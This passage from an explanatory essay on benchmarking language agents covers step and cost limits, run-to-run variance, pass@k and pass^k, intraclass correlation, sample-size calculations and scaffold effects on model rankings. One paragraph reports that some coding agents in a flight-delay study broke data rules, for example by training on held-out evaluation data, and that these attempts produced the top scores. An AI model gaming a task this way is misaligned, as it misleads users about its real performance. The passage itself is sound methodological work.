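Many episodes end in truncation, which happens when the agent reaches a limit on steps, tokens, money or time. BrowserGym suggests a limit of 10 steps for MiniWoB's simple pages, 30 for WebArena and AssistantBench, and 50 for the harder WorkArena tasks. ResearchGym gave its own agent $10 and 12 hours per run, while Claude Code and Codex had $20 and 24 hours.

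A limit can decide which agent comes first. Imagine two agents that attempt the same ten tasks:

- Agent A solves five tasks, after 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14 steps, and would never solve the others.
- Agent B solves eight tasks, after 9, 16, 18, 24, 27, 33, 38 and 45 steps, and would never solve the other two.

Suppose also that a step costs $0.20 for A and $0.05 for B. The number of tasks solved is then:

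| Limit | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 3 | 1 |
| 20 steps | 5 | 3 |
| 30 steps | 5 | 5 |
| 50 steps | 5 | 8 |
| $2 | 3 | 7 |

Agent A beats agent B when episodes are limited to 20 steps, but B wins when the limit is 50. A limit of $2 also favours B, because it pays for 40 of B's steps but only 10 of A's. Both rankings are valid, because A suits someone who needs quick answers and B suits someone who can wait.

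Brockman and colleagues' warning that extra computation inflates final performance therefore applies to language agents too. Testers can report a curve of tasks solved against steps or dollars instead of a single score. They can draw the curve from one set of runs with a high limit, as long as the agents have no information about that limit. ResearchGym's agent does have this information, since it receives the elapsed time after every five actions and instructions to use all the time available, so it might have planned differently with half the time.

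Claw-Eval provides some evidence that budgets affect models unequally. It varied how much reasoning models could do and measured how many workflow tasks they solved in all three attempts. From the lowest budget to the highest, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 percentage points and GPT-5.4 gained at most 3.7, so the difference between them shifted by about 20 points or more. A reasoning budget doesn't cut off the episode, but it has a similar effect on comparisons between models.

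Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each ResearchGym task another $10 and 12 hours, but the results didn't improve. Progress usually levelled off after about nine hours, and the agent spent much of the remaining time on retries and debugging.

ResearchGym excludes from its time limit any time spent waiting to retry when a model provider is overloaded, since the delay has nothing to do with the agent. A cost budget is harder to enforce, because Claude Code and Codex report their costs only after a complete turn, by which time they may have exceeded the budget.

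The tester must also decide how to score a truncated episode. If an agent finished the work but ran out of steps while double-checking it, a check of the final state would correctly pass the agent. But if the request was impossible, the same check would wrongly pass an agent that spent all its steps searching and never told the customer it couldn't be done. Reporting how many passes and failures ended in truncation would let readers find such cases in the logs.

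## How much identical runs differ

The same agent can get different scores on two runs even when the environment is reset perfectly and the checker never makes a mistake. In CartPole, fixing the seed prevents this as long as the trained agent always takes the action it rates highest, but no single setting prevents it for a language agent.

### Where the differences come from

The most obvious source is sampling. A language model gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ. The inference engine, which is the software that runs the model, converts these scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

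pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at temperature 0 the engine takes the top one. Testers who want repeatable results therefore often choose temperature 0.

The scores themselves can vary, however, because computers round numbers as they add them. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. An inference engine splits the model's sums among many processors, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware and the engine's optimisations. It can also depend on how many requests the engine processes together in a batch to save time, so other users' requests can alter the last digits of a score.

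Such a tiny change matters at temperature 0 when two tokens are nearly tied, because the model always picks the token with the highest score. If the scores are 5.0001 and 5.0000, swapping them changes which token is picked. That token becomes part of the context for every later token, so the two replies can diverge. At temperature 1, the same swap would hardly affect the probabilities, since both tokens have almost the same chance of being picked.

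Temperature also doesn't affect anything outside the model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow or unstable services, rate limits, retries, timeouts and the scoring method as further sources of variation. In its experiments, a query that took more than 120 seconds counted as a wrong answer. Even harmless details can make runs differ. If a test report gives a running time of 0.12 seconds in one episode and 0.13 in another, the model's contexts are no longer identical.

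In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) kept the model names and scaffold versions constant but couldn't control the software version, load or routing behind the hosted models.

### Ten runs of each agent

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the combined effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues whose tests OpenAI audited. They used three models: Qwen3-32B, a general model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers recommend. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, which produced 60,000 trajectories.

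The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the ten runs:

| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
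| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at temperature 0 solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, so a researcher who ran it only once could have published any score in that range.

The standard deviation was larger at temperature 0 for four of the six pairs of model and scaffold, and smaller for none. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so this is weak evidence that temperature 0 makes scores less stable, but scores clearly still varied between runs. According to the paper's abstract, standard deviations exceed 1.5 points even at temperature 0, but this is true of only three of the six pairs.

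Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average, by 11 points in nano-agent and by about 15 in R2E-Gym. A tester who chose it for repeatability would have tested a much weaker agent, and the scores would still have varied between runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues then compared pairs of nano-agent trajectories token by token. At the recommended temperatures, the median first difference was at token 5 for DeepSWE-preview, 9 for Qwen3-32B and 115 for Devstral-2. At temperature 0, the medians were 56, 32 and 212. All of these positions are within the first 1% of the trajectory, so temperature 0 delayed the first difference only slightly.

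In one example, Qwen3-32B had to make a class called `Paginator` in the Django web framework work with Python's ordinary loops. Two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. They diverged at the next token, where the first agent planned to search for the class and the second planned to check the Django source code. The first agent searched a single file, whose location it had assumed. The file was correct, but the agent inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second agent searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and solved the task.

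The change of wording plausibly led to the different search and then to the different result, although one pair of trajectories can't prove it. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify these differences, but they didn't test this. An early split doesn't always change the outcome. Nearly all of Devstral-2's trajectories in nano-agent split early, yet on about three-quarters of the tasks, five attempts would typically all succeed or all fail.

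### At least one success, or success every time

An average score doesn't show whether an agent solves the same tasks in every run. Two other measures do. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose a benchmark has N tasks, a tester runs each one m times, and task i succeeds cᵢ times. Bjarnason and colleagues use these estimates:

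pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, or zero if b is larger than a. The formulas cover every possible group of k attempts from the m that the tester ran. pass@k is the fraction of these groups with at least one success, and pass^k is the fraction with only successes.

Take ten runs and k = 5, so that there are C(10, 5) = 252 possible groups.

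- A task with seven successes has only three failures, so every group of five contains a success and pass@5 is 1. The number of groups made up entirely of successes is C(7, 5) = 21, so pass^5 is 21/252, or 0.083.
- A task with three successes has seven failures. Of the 252 groups, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. No group can contain five successes, so pass^5 is 0.

A benchmark consisting of these two tasks would have a pass@1 of 50%, a pass@5 of about 96% and a pass^5 of about 4%.

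Counting groups avoids the upward bias of raising the observed success rate to the fifth power. For the task with seven successes, the fifth power gives 0.7⁵ = 0.168, twice the estimate above. The bias arises because the observed rate is uncertain, and a rate that is too high by chance raises the result more than an equally large error downward lowers it.

Here are the results for five of the 12 configurations, in per cent:

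| Agent | Temperature | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | Gap between pass@5 and pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 76.2 | 49.1 | 27.1 |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 0 | 63.8 | 76.8 | 48.4 | 28.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 52.9 | 15.5 | 37.4 |
| Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 | 59.3 | 11.6 | 47.7 |
| Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym | 0 | 35.4 | 60.3 | 11.6 | 48.7 |

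The gap in the last column is the share of tasks on which some of the five attempts succeeded and others failed. For Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym, this is nearly half the tasks. The paper reports a largest gap of 24.9 points between optimistic and pessimistic performance, but this is the difference between pass@1 and pass@5. The difference between pass^5 and pass@5 is about twice as large.

In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2 have almost the same pass@1 at their recommended temperatures. Over five attempts, Devstral-2 solves more tasks at least once (pass@5), while DeepSWE-preview solves more tasks every time (pass^5). Which model is better depends on how it will be used. The pass@k metric suits a programmer who can run a test suite on five attempts and keep one that works, while pass^k, which Yao and colleagues used in τ-bench, suits customer service, where every customer gets only one attempt.

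### Steady averages and unsteady tasks

The average score can be fairly stable even when many individual results change. In an early example, *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software issues. The runs solved 17.94% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 0.49 percentage points. But 32.67% of the tasks were solved in at least one run, so the runs often solved different tasks.

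Simple probability explains most of this. If an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, and the tasks don't influence each other, the standard deviation of a run's score is

σ = (1/N) √(Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Suppose 200 of 500 tasks are coin flips and the other 300 always turn out the same way. Then σ is √50 / 500, or 1.4 points, which is close to what Bjarnason and colleagues measured. Lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel out. If a server failure affected many tasks at once, they would cancel less and the score would vary more.

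The formula also shows that spreads should shrink as agents approach a perfect score. With an average success rate of 95% on 500 tasks, σ can't be more than about 1 point. But the gap between two such agents will usually be small too, so they aren't necessarily easier to rank.

Even on a small benchmark, an agent's average score can be stable across runs while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent based on GLM-5.1 five times on 16 scenarios, each with two simulated users. The main score, which averages objective checks with ratings from model judges, had a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Of the 32 combinations of scenario and user, 15 passed the objective checks in all five runs and one failed in all five. The other 16, half the benchmark, had mixed results, though *AgentLens* describes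 the instability as concentrated in a small set of cases. The agent's pass@5 was therefore 97% and its pass^5 was 47%.

On a single long task, nothing cancels out. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaaS-Bench*, built 106 tasks from real business software such as accounting and customer-management systems, and most of the tasks take more than 100 steps. Before every episode, they restored the software to the same starting state. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one task, a workflow for handling an employee's grievance, three times:

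| Score | Points out of 28 | What the agent completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 0 | nothing that the checker tested |
| 0.214 | 6 | the grievance record, an employee transfer and a training programme |
| 0.679 | 19 | all the work in the personnel system, two expenses and three follow-up tasks |

The best of these attempts failed only at a later stage in an event-ticketing system, and the agent continued with the parts that didn't depend on that stage. The benchmark's strict measure requires every check to pass, so all three attempts counted as failures.

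Some other models' scores also varied between runs. On an expense-reimbursement task, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10, 0.10 and 0.70, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 every time. Qwen's best score equalled that of Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus was run only once, so the comparison doesn't show which is more dependable.

Shi, Li and colleagues attribute the differences to early choices, such as which application to open first or whether to retry a failed operation. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unhelpful form may not have enough steps left to recover. The identical resets don't fully rule out the environment as a cause, as they claim, because page loading times can still vary after a reset. They chose these tasks as striking examples, so results over the whole benchmark are a better guide to the typical effect. There, taking the best of three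 attempts raised the average score of four models by roughly 8 points.

### Intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues describe consistency with a single number, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which researchers in psychology and medicine use to judge how reliable a measurement is. It separates two kinds of variance. The between-task variance, σ_b², is large if an agent finds some tasks easy and others hard. The within-task variance, σ_w², is large if repeated attempts at the same task give different results. The coefficient is the between-task share of the total:

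ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

Two agents can have the same average score on a benchmark but different intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs). The ICC is 1 for an agent that solves the same half of the tasks on every run, and 0 for an agent that has a 50% chance of solving each task.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times per question on two benchmarks. GAIA's questions require reasoning and tools and come in three levels of difficulty, while FRAMES tests whether an agent can combine facts from several documents. On GAIA, the ICC ranged from 0.304, for GPT-4o with web search on the hardest level, to 0.774, for GPT-5 with web search on the easiest. On a sample of 50 FRAMES questions, it ranged from 0.496 to 0.735. The estimates stabilized after 8 to 16 attempts per question on GAIA's two easier levels but needed about 32 on the hardest, so an ICC from three or four attempts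 isn't very informative.

A higher ICC doesn't always mean a more consistent agent. On GAIA's hardest level, moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 raised accuracy from 6.6% to 44.2% and the ICC from 0.304 to 0.629, and Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that consistency improved dramatically. But the within-task variance implied by their figures roughly doubled, from about 0.04 to 0.09. For pass-or-fail results, the chance that two attempts at the same question have different outcomes is twice this variance, so outcomes would differ about 9% of the time for GPT-4o and about 19% for GPT-5.

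GPT-4o nearly always failed, so its results were consistent. Its ICC was still low, mainly because almost all the questions were too hard for it, which left little between-task variance. The within-task variance or pass^k is easier to interpret when judging how far to trust one attempt. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the within-task variance along with the ICC.

### How many runs a two-point gain requires

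Suppose a developer wants to show that a change to an agent raises the share of benchmark tasks it solves by two percentage points. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single run's score, m the number of runs of each version, and Δ the true gain. The average of m runs has a standard deviation of σ/√m, and the difference between the two versions' averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/m).

By the usual convention, a test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when there is no difference, and it should have an 80% chance of detecting a real one. These two requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations, so Δ has to be at least 2.80 times σ√(2/m). Solving for m gives

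m ≥ 15.7 σ² / Δ²

If σ is 1.5 points, the median in the experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, and Δ is 2 points, then m is at least 8.8. The developer therefore needs nine runs of each version, or 9,000 episodes in total on a benchmark of 500 tasks. The number of runs depends heavily on σ, ranging from two of each version if σ is 0.7, the smallest value they observed, to 13 if it is 1.8, the largest. Detecting a gain of one point at the median σ takes 36 runs of each version, because halving the gain quadruples the number of runs.

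With one run of each version and σ = 1.5, two identical agents will differ by two points or more in about a third of comparisons. An agent that is truly two points better will score lower than the other about 17% of the time.

Using a smaller benchmark doesn't reduce the number of episodes the developer has to run. With 50 tasks of the same kind instead of 500, σ² is ten times as large, so the developer needs about 89 runs of each version instead of nine. Either way, that is roughly 4,400 episodes per version.

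All of this concerns a gain on the benchmark's own tasks. To estimate how well an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, the developer also has to allow for an unrepresentative selection. Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of the average score over N tasks and m runs as

σ_b²/N + σ_w²/(N·m)

Running each task more times reduces only the error from within-task variance, while adding tasks also reduces the error from between-task variance. With a budget of 400 episodes and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance, four attempts at each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% smaller than 40 attempts at each of ten tasks. It is therefore best to use every available task before adding repeats.

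Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied a case where the user cares about only one task. They gave coding agents a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. The score, called AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148 on a million flights the agents never had access to. The study tested six agents, built from three scaffolds with two models each, and each agent attempted the task 52 times.

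Among attempts that followed the rules, the agents' average scores ranged from 0.7361 to 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The standard deviation of a single agent's scores was typically 0.0107, so two attempts by the same agent usually differed by more than the average scores of the best and worst agents did. Nearly all of this variation came from differences in the programs the agents wrote, because rerunning a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002.

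Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that if two agents using the same model were compared over three attempts each, the weaker agent would come out ahead 28–44% of the time. By the formula above, detecting even the widest gap among the six agents would take about 20 attempts per agent, and detecting the widest gap between two scaffolds with the same model would take about 66.

Running an agent a few times still helps when the goal is one good program. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as the gap between the best and worst agents. But the user has to check the attempts for rule violations before choosing one by score. Ten of the 312 attempts broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and these ten included the seven highest scores in the experiment.

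### The earlier lesson from deep reinforcement learning

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning ran into the same problem some years earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) argued that randomness in the environments and the learning methods made reported improvements hard to interpret. As benchmarks came to require more computation, researchers began to compare algorithms after only a few runs per task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommended reporting intervals instead of single numbers, and using averages that a few extreme runs can't distort.

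In deep reinforcement learning, one run usually meant training a new agent from scratch. The seed determined the network's initial weights and the agent's random exploration. An early lucky action could change the experience the agent later learned from, much as an early token changes a language model's context. Two runs of the same algorithm could produce one agent that had mastered a task and another that had not.

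The same statistical advice applies to developers of language agents, who should decide on the number of runs in advance and report all of them with their spread, rather than pick the best one.

The ten runs of DeepSWE-preview are convincing evidence that this particular model solves more issues than Qwen3-32B at the recommended temperatures, with 31.4% against 16.4% in nano-agent. But all ten used the same trained weights, so they don't show whether repeating the training would produce the same gain. Testing the training method would require training several models and evaluating each of them several times, which hardly anyone can afford at the scale of a modern language model.

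Seeds are also less useful with a hosted language model than with a simulator and a small network on one machine, where recording the seed gives a researcher a good chance of reproducing a run. The seed doesn't control a hosted model's batching, server load or software updates. In the flight-delay experiment, the seed number was only a label that the code never read.

A developer who trains ten CartPole agents can use the best one, which will continue to balance the pole just as well. But users still see a language agent's performance vary between runs after its release. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0 on one run of the grievance task and 0.679 on another with the same weights, so its developer could not have avoided the low score by choosing a better copy.

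## What the scaffold does, and how comparisons hold it fixed

Gym assigned version numbers to environments but not to agents, which Brockman and colleagues deliberately left undefined. This suited reinforcement learning because researchers wanted to compare the agents' code.

Tests of language agents usually rank models rather than agents. A model can act only through a scaffold, so a leaderboard entry that names only the model omits part of what produced the score. The scaffold may account for the gap between two entries, but readers cannot tell whether it does unless the testers described it or held it constant.

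### The scaffold's jobs

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) divides a scaffold into six components: an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a store for state and files, and a layer for checks and permissions. During an episode, these components build the context, offer tools, parse replies, retry after failures, summarise the history, keep memories and determine when to stop. These jobs overlap, so adding one tool affects several of them. It puts another description in the context, gives the parser new arguments to handle, and produces errors that need a retry rule.

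Not every scaffold does all of these jobs. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, can run a "condenser" before a model call to replace older history with a summary. Simpler scaffolds send the whole history with every call.

How an attempt stops is easy to overlook. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Kimi K2.7 on simulated office work in four scaffolds. Sometimes the model reasoned about what to do next and then sent neither an action nor any visible text. This happened in 40.5% of attempts in Pi CLI and 6.75% in Codex CLI, but never in OpenCode or DeepAgents. More than 99% of the attempts in Pi and Codex still ended normally, so a normal finish doesn't show that the model carried out what it had planned. The missing actions don't explain Kimi's low scores in Pi and Codex, however, because the affected attempts scored only slightly below the others in the same scaffold.

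### One bug under two scaffolds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, built three scaffolds for fixing software issues from SWE-bench Verified. All three allowed 50 steps of up to 120 seconds each. The simplest and the most elaborate did the same jobs very differently:

| Job | Minimal scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Building the context | every earlier step in order, up to about 200,000 tokens | the most relevant material first, up to about 32,000 tokens |
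| Offering tools | all tools, with long descriptions | tools relevant to the task, with short descriptions |
| Parsing | basic, with one second chance | tidies up the reply, then validates it |
| Retrying failed tools | never; passes on the raw error | up to three attempts; passes on a structured error |
| Summarising | never | condenses older steps |
| Remembering | the history itself | a keyword search for five older steps, and ten saved checkpoints |
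| Checking and stopping | accepts an empty solution | checks every step, rejects an empty solution, and can return to a checkpoint |

Suppose an agent has to fix a function that rejects some valid dates. The turning points in this invented example match patterns that Zhang, Xu and colleagues found in their logs.

In the minimal scaffold, the model finds the function at step 4. It then opens a dozen other files, and their contents accumulate in the context. By step 25, it has lost track of the function and searches for it again. Its fix passes the test for the reported bug but breaks a leap-year test. The model is still repairing the fix when the episode ends in failure at step 50.

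In the full scaffold, the history stays short, and the keyword search retrieves step 4 when the model needs it. The first edit fails because the model misquoted the line it was replacing, and the scaffold flags the failure. The model then runs a test command that selects no tests. It could easily mistake the lack of errors for success, but the scaffold's check reports that nothing ran. The model runs the right tests, finds the problem with leap years, fixes it and submits at step 30.

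The model, the environment and the checker were the same both times. The full scaffold could also have done worse, if a summary had dropped the detail about leap years or a return to an earlier checkpoint had thrown away a good edit. A full scaffold doesn't always use more computation either, since in the real experiment it used fewer tokens than the minimal one with all three models.

The experiment can't show which job made the difference, because the two scaffolds differ in all of them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest changing one layer at a time in future work.

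### The closed-loop argument

Zhang, Xu and colleagues explain the scaffold's influence with the idea of feedback from control theory. A heater without a thermostat, for example, is an open-loop system, because it gives out heat whatever the temperature of the room. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and adjusting the heater. This feedback keeps the room at a steady temperature, which a more powerful heater alone would not do.

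In their argument, the model on its own is an open-loop system, and the scaffold is the controller that closes the loop. Let sₜ be the agent's own state at step t, meaning its context window and stored memories (not the environment state). The scaffold selects a part of it, c(sₜ), to show the model, and the model π_θ draws an action aₜ. The environment returns an observation oₜ, and the scaffold, acting as the controller C_H, updates the agent's state:

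aₜ ~ π_θ(· | c(sₜ)),  sₜ₊₁ = C_H(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

The model has no access to anything outside c(sₜ), and it remembers nothing between steps unless the scaffold puts it back in the context. Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that reliability over a long task depends on three properties of the scaffold:

- **Stability:** the expected distance V from the goal never grows, so E[V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ] ≤ V(sₜ).
- **Context drift:** the context moves away from the original task. They define drift as the statistical divergence between the current context and the first one.
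- **Control lag:** the number of steps between the scaffold's detection of a problem and the arrival of a corrective signal at the model.

On this view, a better model causes fewer problems, but upgrading the model doesn't improve the response once a problem has occurred.

The last claim is too strong. In the laptop order described earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered from a failed click and GPT-4o didn't, although the scaffold handled errors the same way for both. Stability also depends on the model, because the model's action affects the next state. A model that typed at random would make no progress in any scaffold. The definition of drift is also questionable, since a context ought to change as the agent learns about the task.

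The argument does show that a model can't correct an error the scaffold hides from it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues go further and propose that, for long tasks and models of similar ability, the choice of scaffold often affects scores at least as much as the choice of model, as it did in their experiment. Limiting the claim to similar models makes it more likely to hold, because such models will score similarly in any one scaffold.

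The paper's demand for disclosure doesn't depend on the control theory. The paper calls for every benchmark submission to include a "Harness Card" with seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Under scheduling, for example, the developer would describe the agent loop and the rules for retrying, delegating and stopping. A reader could then compare two cards for differences that might explain a gap in scores.

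Surprisingly, the proposed fields omit the wording of the system prompt. *Position* (2026), a paper about coding benchmarks, would require the scaffold's version and a hash of the environment, a short string that changes if the files do. Readers can learn more from a version number than from a card if the scaffold's code is public, but a card may be the most that outsiders can get for a product with private code.

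### Three comparisons that can disagree

When scaffolds are disclosed, readers can see that two of them differ, but not how the models would have ranked if the scaffolds had been the same. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept two designs for ranking models. A fixed-scaffold comparison runs every model in the same scaffold, and a crossed comparison runs several models in each of several scaffolds. Another common practice is to test each model in its developer's best scaffold.

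Imagine that one developer makes model A and scaffold X, and another makes model B and scaffold Y. The percentages of tasks solved are:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 52 | 58 |

The three comparisons give different results, all of them correct, because they measure different things. When both models use the same scaffold, A leads by eight points in X and B leads by eight in Y. When each model uses its own developer's scaffold, A leads 60 to 58. The crossed comparison, which tests both models in both scaffolds, gives each an average of 55 and shows that each does better in its own developer's scaffold.

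### The same scaffold for every model

Claw-Eval compares 14 models on one fixed scaffold. The scaffold has 11 built-in tools for running shell commands, reading and editing files, searching code, using the web and handling media. Individual tasks add their own tools, such as access to a simulated email service. Ye and colleagues gave no model a special prompt, code path or retry rule. They decided against commercial products such as Claude Code because these have different tools and retry policies. These products also change with each release, so nobody could reproduce the scores after an update.

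mini-SWE-agent takes the idea further by removing most of the scaffold. According to mini-swe-agent's *Mini SWE Agent* page, the agent class has only about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is bash, the standard command line. Every step adds to the message history, which goes to the model in full, so the scaffold has no summaries that could lose information. Each command runs independently, which means that changing to another folder in one command has no effect on the next. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) describes how version 1 returned formatting errors and timeouts to the model and let it continue. The episode ended when the model submitted its work or reached a cost or step limit.

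SWE-bench's developers created its "bash only" leaderboard specifically to compare language models, and they use mini-SWE-agent as its scaffold. They say they fix bugs and clarify the prompt but don't tune the scaffold for higher scores. This matters because tuning it on one model's failures would tend to help that model most.

Even a standard scaffold changes over time. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the text of the reply, while version 2 uses the models' built-in format for tool calls. The SWE-bench developers also stopped setting the temperature to 0 in version 2. They warn that results from the two versions aren't necessarily comparable, and the leaderboard shows which version produced each score. The research group Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified with its own scaffold. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, it significantly upgraded this scaffold in February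 2026. If a new model beats a score from before such an upgrade, the improvement may not be due to the model.

A fixed-scaffold comparison can show that one model did better than another in that scaffold, but not that the order would be the same with a different scaffold.

### Whether a shared scaffold is neutral

The main objection to a fixed scaffold is that it can favour some models over others. Its editing tool may be familiar to one model and new to another, perhaps because the first model's developer trained it with that tool. Even a bare command line favours models that are good at writing shell commands and managing long histories.

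Which models will benefit from a scaffold is also hard to predict. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* concludes that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, whereas *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found that Claude Opus, the reference model in its analysis, gained the most from structured scaffolds. Testers therefore can't correct for a scaffold's effect based only on a model's general ability.

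Claw-Eval is open to this objection because Claude Code was one of the inspirations for its scaffold. Ye and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the scaffold doesn't favour Claude. The first is that Claude models don't lead on every measure. For example, GPT-5.4 has the highest pass@3 and pass^3 on tasks with images and video. This is weak evidence, because a model can have an unfair advantage and still come second.

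The second is more direct. Ye and colleagues measured how often the scaffold rejected a tool call because it didn't fit the required format. The rate was 2.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.3% for GLM 5 Turbo and 1.4% for MiMo V2 Pro. Models other than Claude can clearly use the format too.

However, the rejection rate across all 14 models was 3.3%. Since the six best models had rates of 2.1% or less, the other eight must have had more than 3.3% of their calls rejected on average. The format may therefore put some models at a disadvantage, even if it doesn't favor Claude in particular. The rejection rate also doesn't capture poor choices of tool in correctly formatted calls, or how well the prompt and the rest of the tool set suit each model. Ye and colleagues have good evidence against one bias, but to show that their ranking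 doesn't depend on the scaffold, they would have to run the models in another one.

### Crossing models with scaffolds

*When Agents Fail* is a large crossed comparison of models and scaffolds. Its adapter gives every combination of model and scaffold the same tasks, tool permissions, budgets and stopping conditions. Each scaffold keeps its own prompts, context management and rules for recovering from errors, so the results describe whole scaffolds rather than their individual features.

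The study also separates solving a task from finishing properly. An attempt is a "valid completion" if it ends normally and leaves something that the checker can score, whether or not the solution is correct. On a set of SWE-bench tasks, 25 attempts solved the issue but ended abnormally. When an agent scores low despite many valid completions, the problem may be how it planned and carried out its work, while few valid completions point to timeouts, crashes or a bad fit between the model and the scaffold's interface.

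To analyse a crossed comparison, researchers can split each score into four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

In the invented example, the overall average is 55. Both model effects are 0, since A and B have the same average. The scaffold effects are +1 for X and −1 for Y. The remaining interaction effect is +4 when a model runs in its own developer's scaffold and −4 when it doesn't. Almost all the variation comes from how well the model and scaffold fit together.

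Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend a different summary. They calculate the variance across scaffolds for each model and take the average, then do the same across models for each scaffold. In the example, these averages are 17 and 16, which makes the choice of model look nearly as important as the choice of scaffold, even though neither model is better overall. As *MedicalHarness* (2026) explains, both averages include the interaction, which contributes 16 to each here. That study therefore reports the interaction separately, as any crossed comparison should. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also recommend counting how often two models swap ranks between scaffolds, which would reveal the reversal in the example.

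The smallest crossed comparison has two models and two scaffolds, but it still needs repeated runs, because random variation can look like an interaction. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 tasks from τ-bench, with one attempt per task. When it repeated one combination with identical settings, the number of solved tasks rose from 11 to 13.

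Repeated attempts add to the number of episodes this design requires. The main analysis in *When Agents Fail* covers three models, four scaffolds and 739 tasks with four attempts each, or 35,472 episodes. Testing the same models in a single scaffold would have taken 8,868. The additional episodes show whether a model's lead holds across the four scaffolds, but not whether it would hold in others.

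### Model and scaffold as one product

Developers often report scores from their own scaffolds. Claude Code, for example, runs its models in a loop that Anthropic designed and describes in *How the agent loop works*. *Position* points out that comparing scores from different scaffolds means "comparing two systems, not two models".

For many purposes, it is right to compare whole products, each with its own model and scaffold. People who pay for a coding agent use the whole product, and they benefit equally from a better model and a better scaffold. Guo and colleagues regard performance as a property of the pair. Developers may also train a model to work with a particular scaffold, in which case a neutral scaffold tests a combination that few people will use. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, but leading products to find out what the best AI systems can do.

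Gym's users set a precedent by comparing complete agents, but they were asked to link to their source code, which the developer of a commercial product may keep private.

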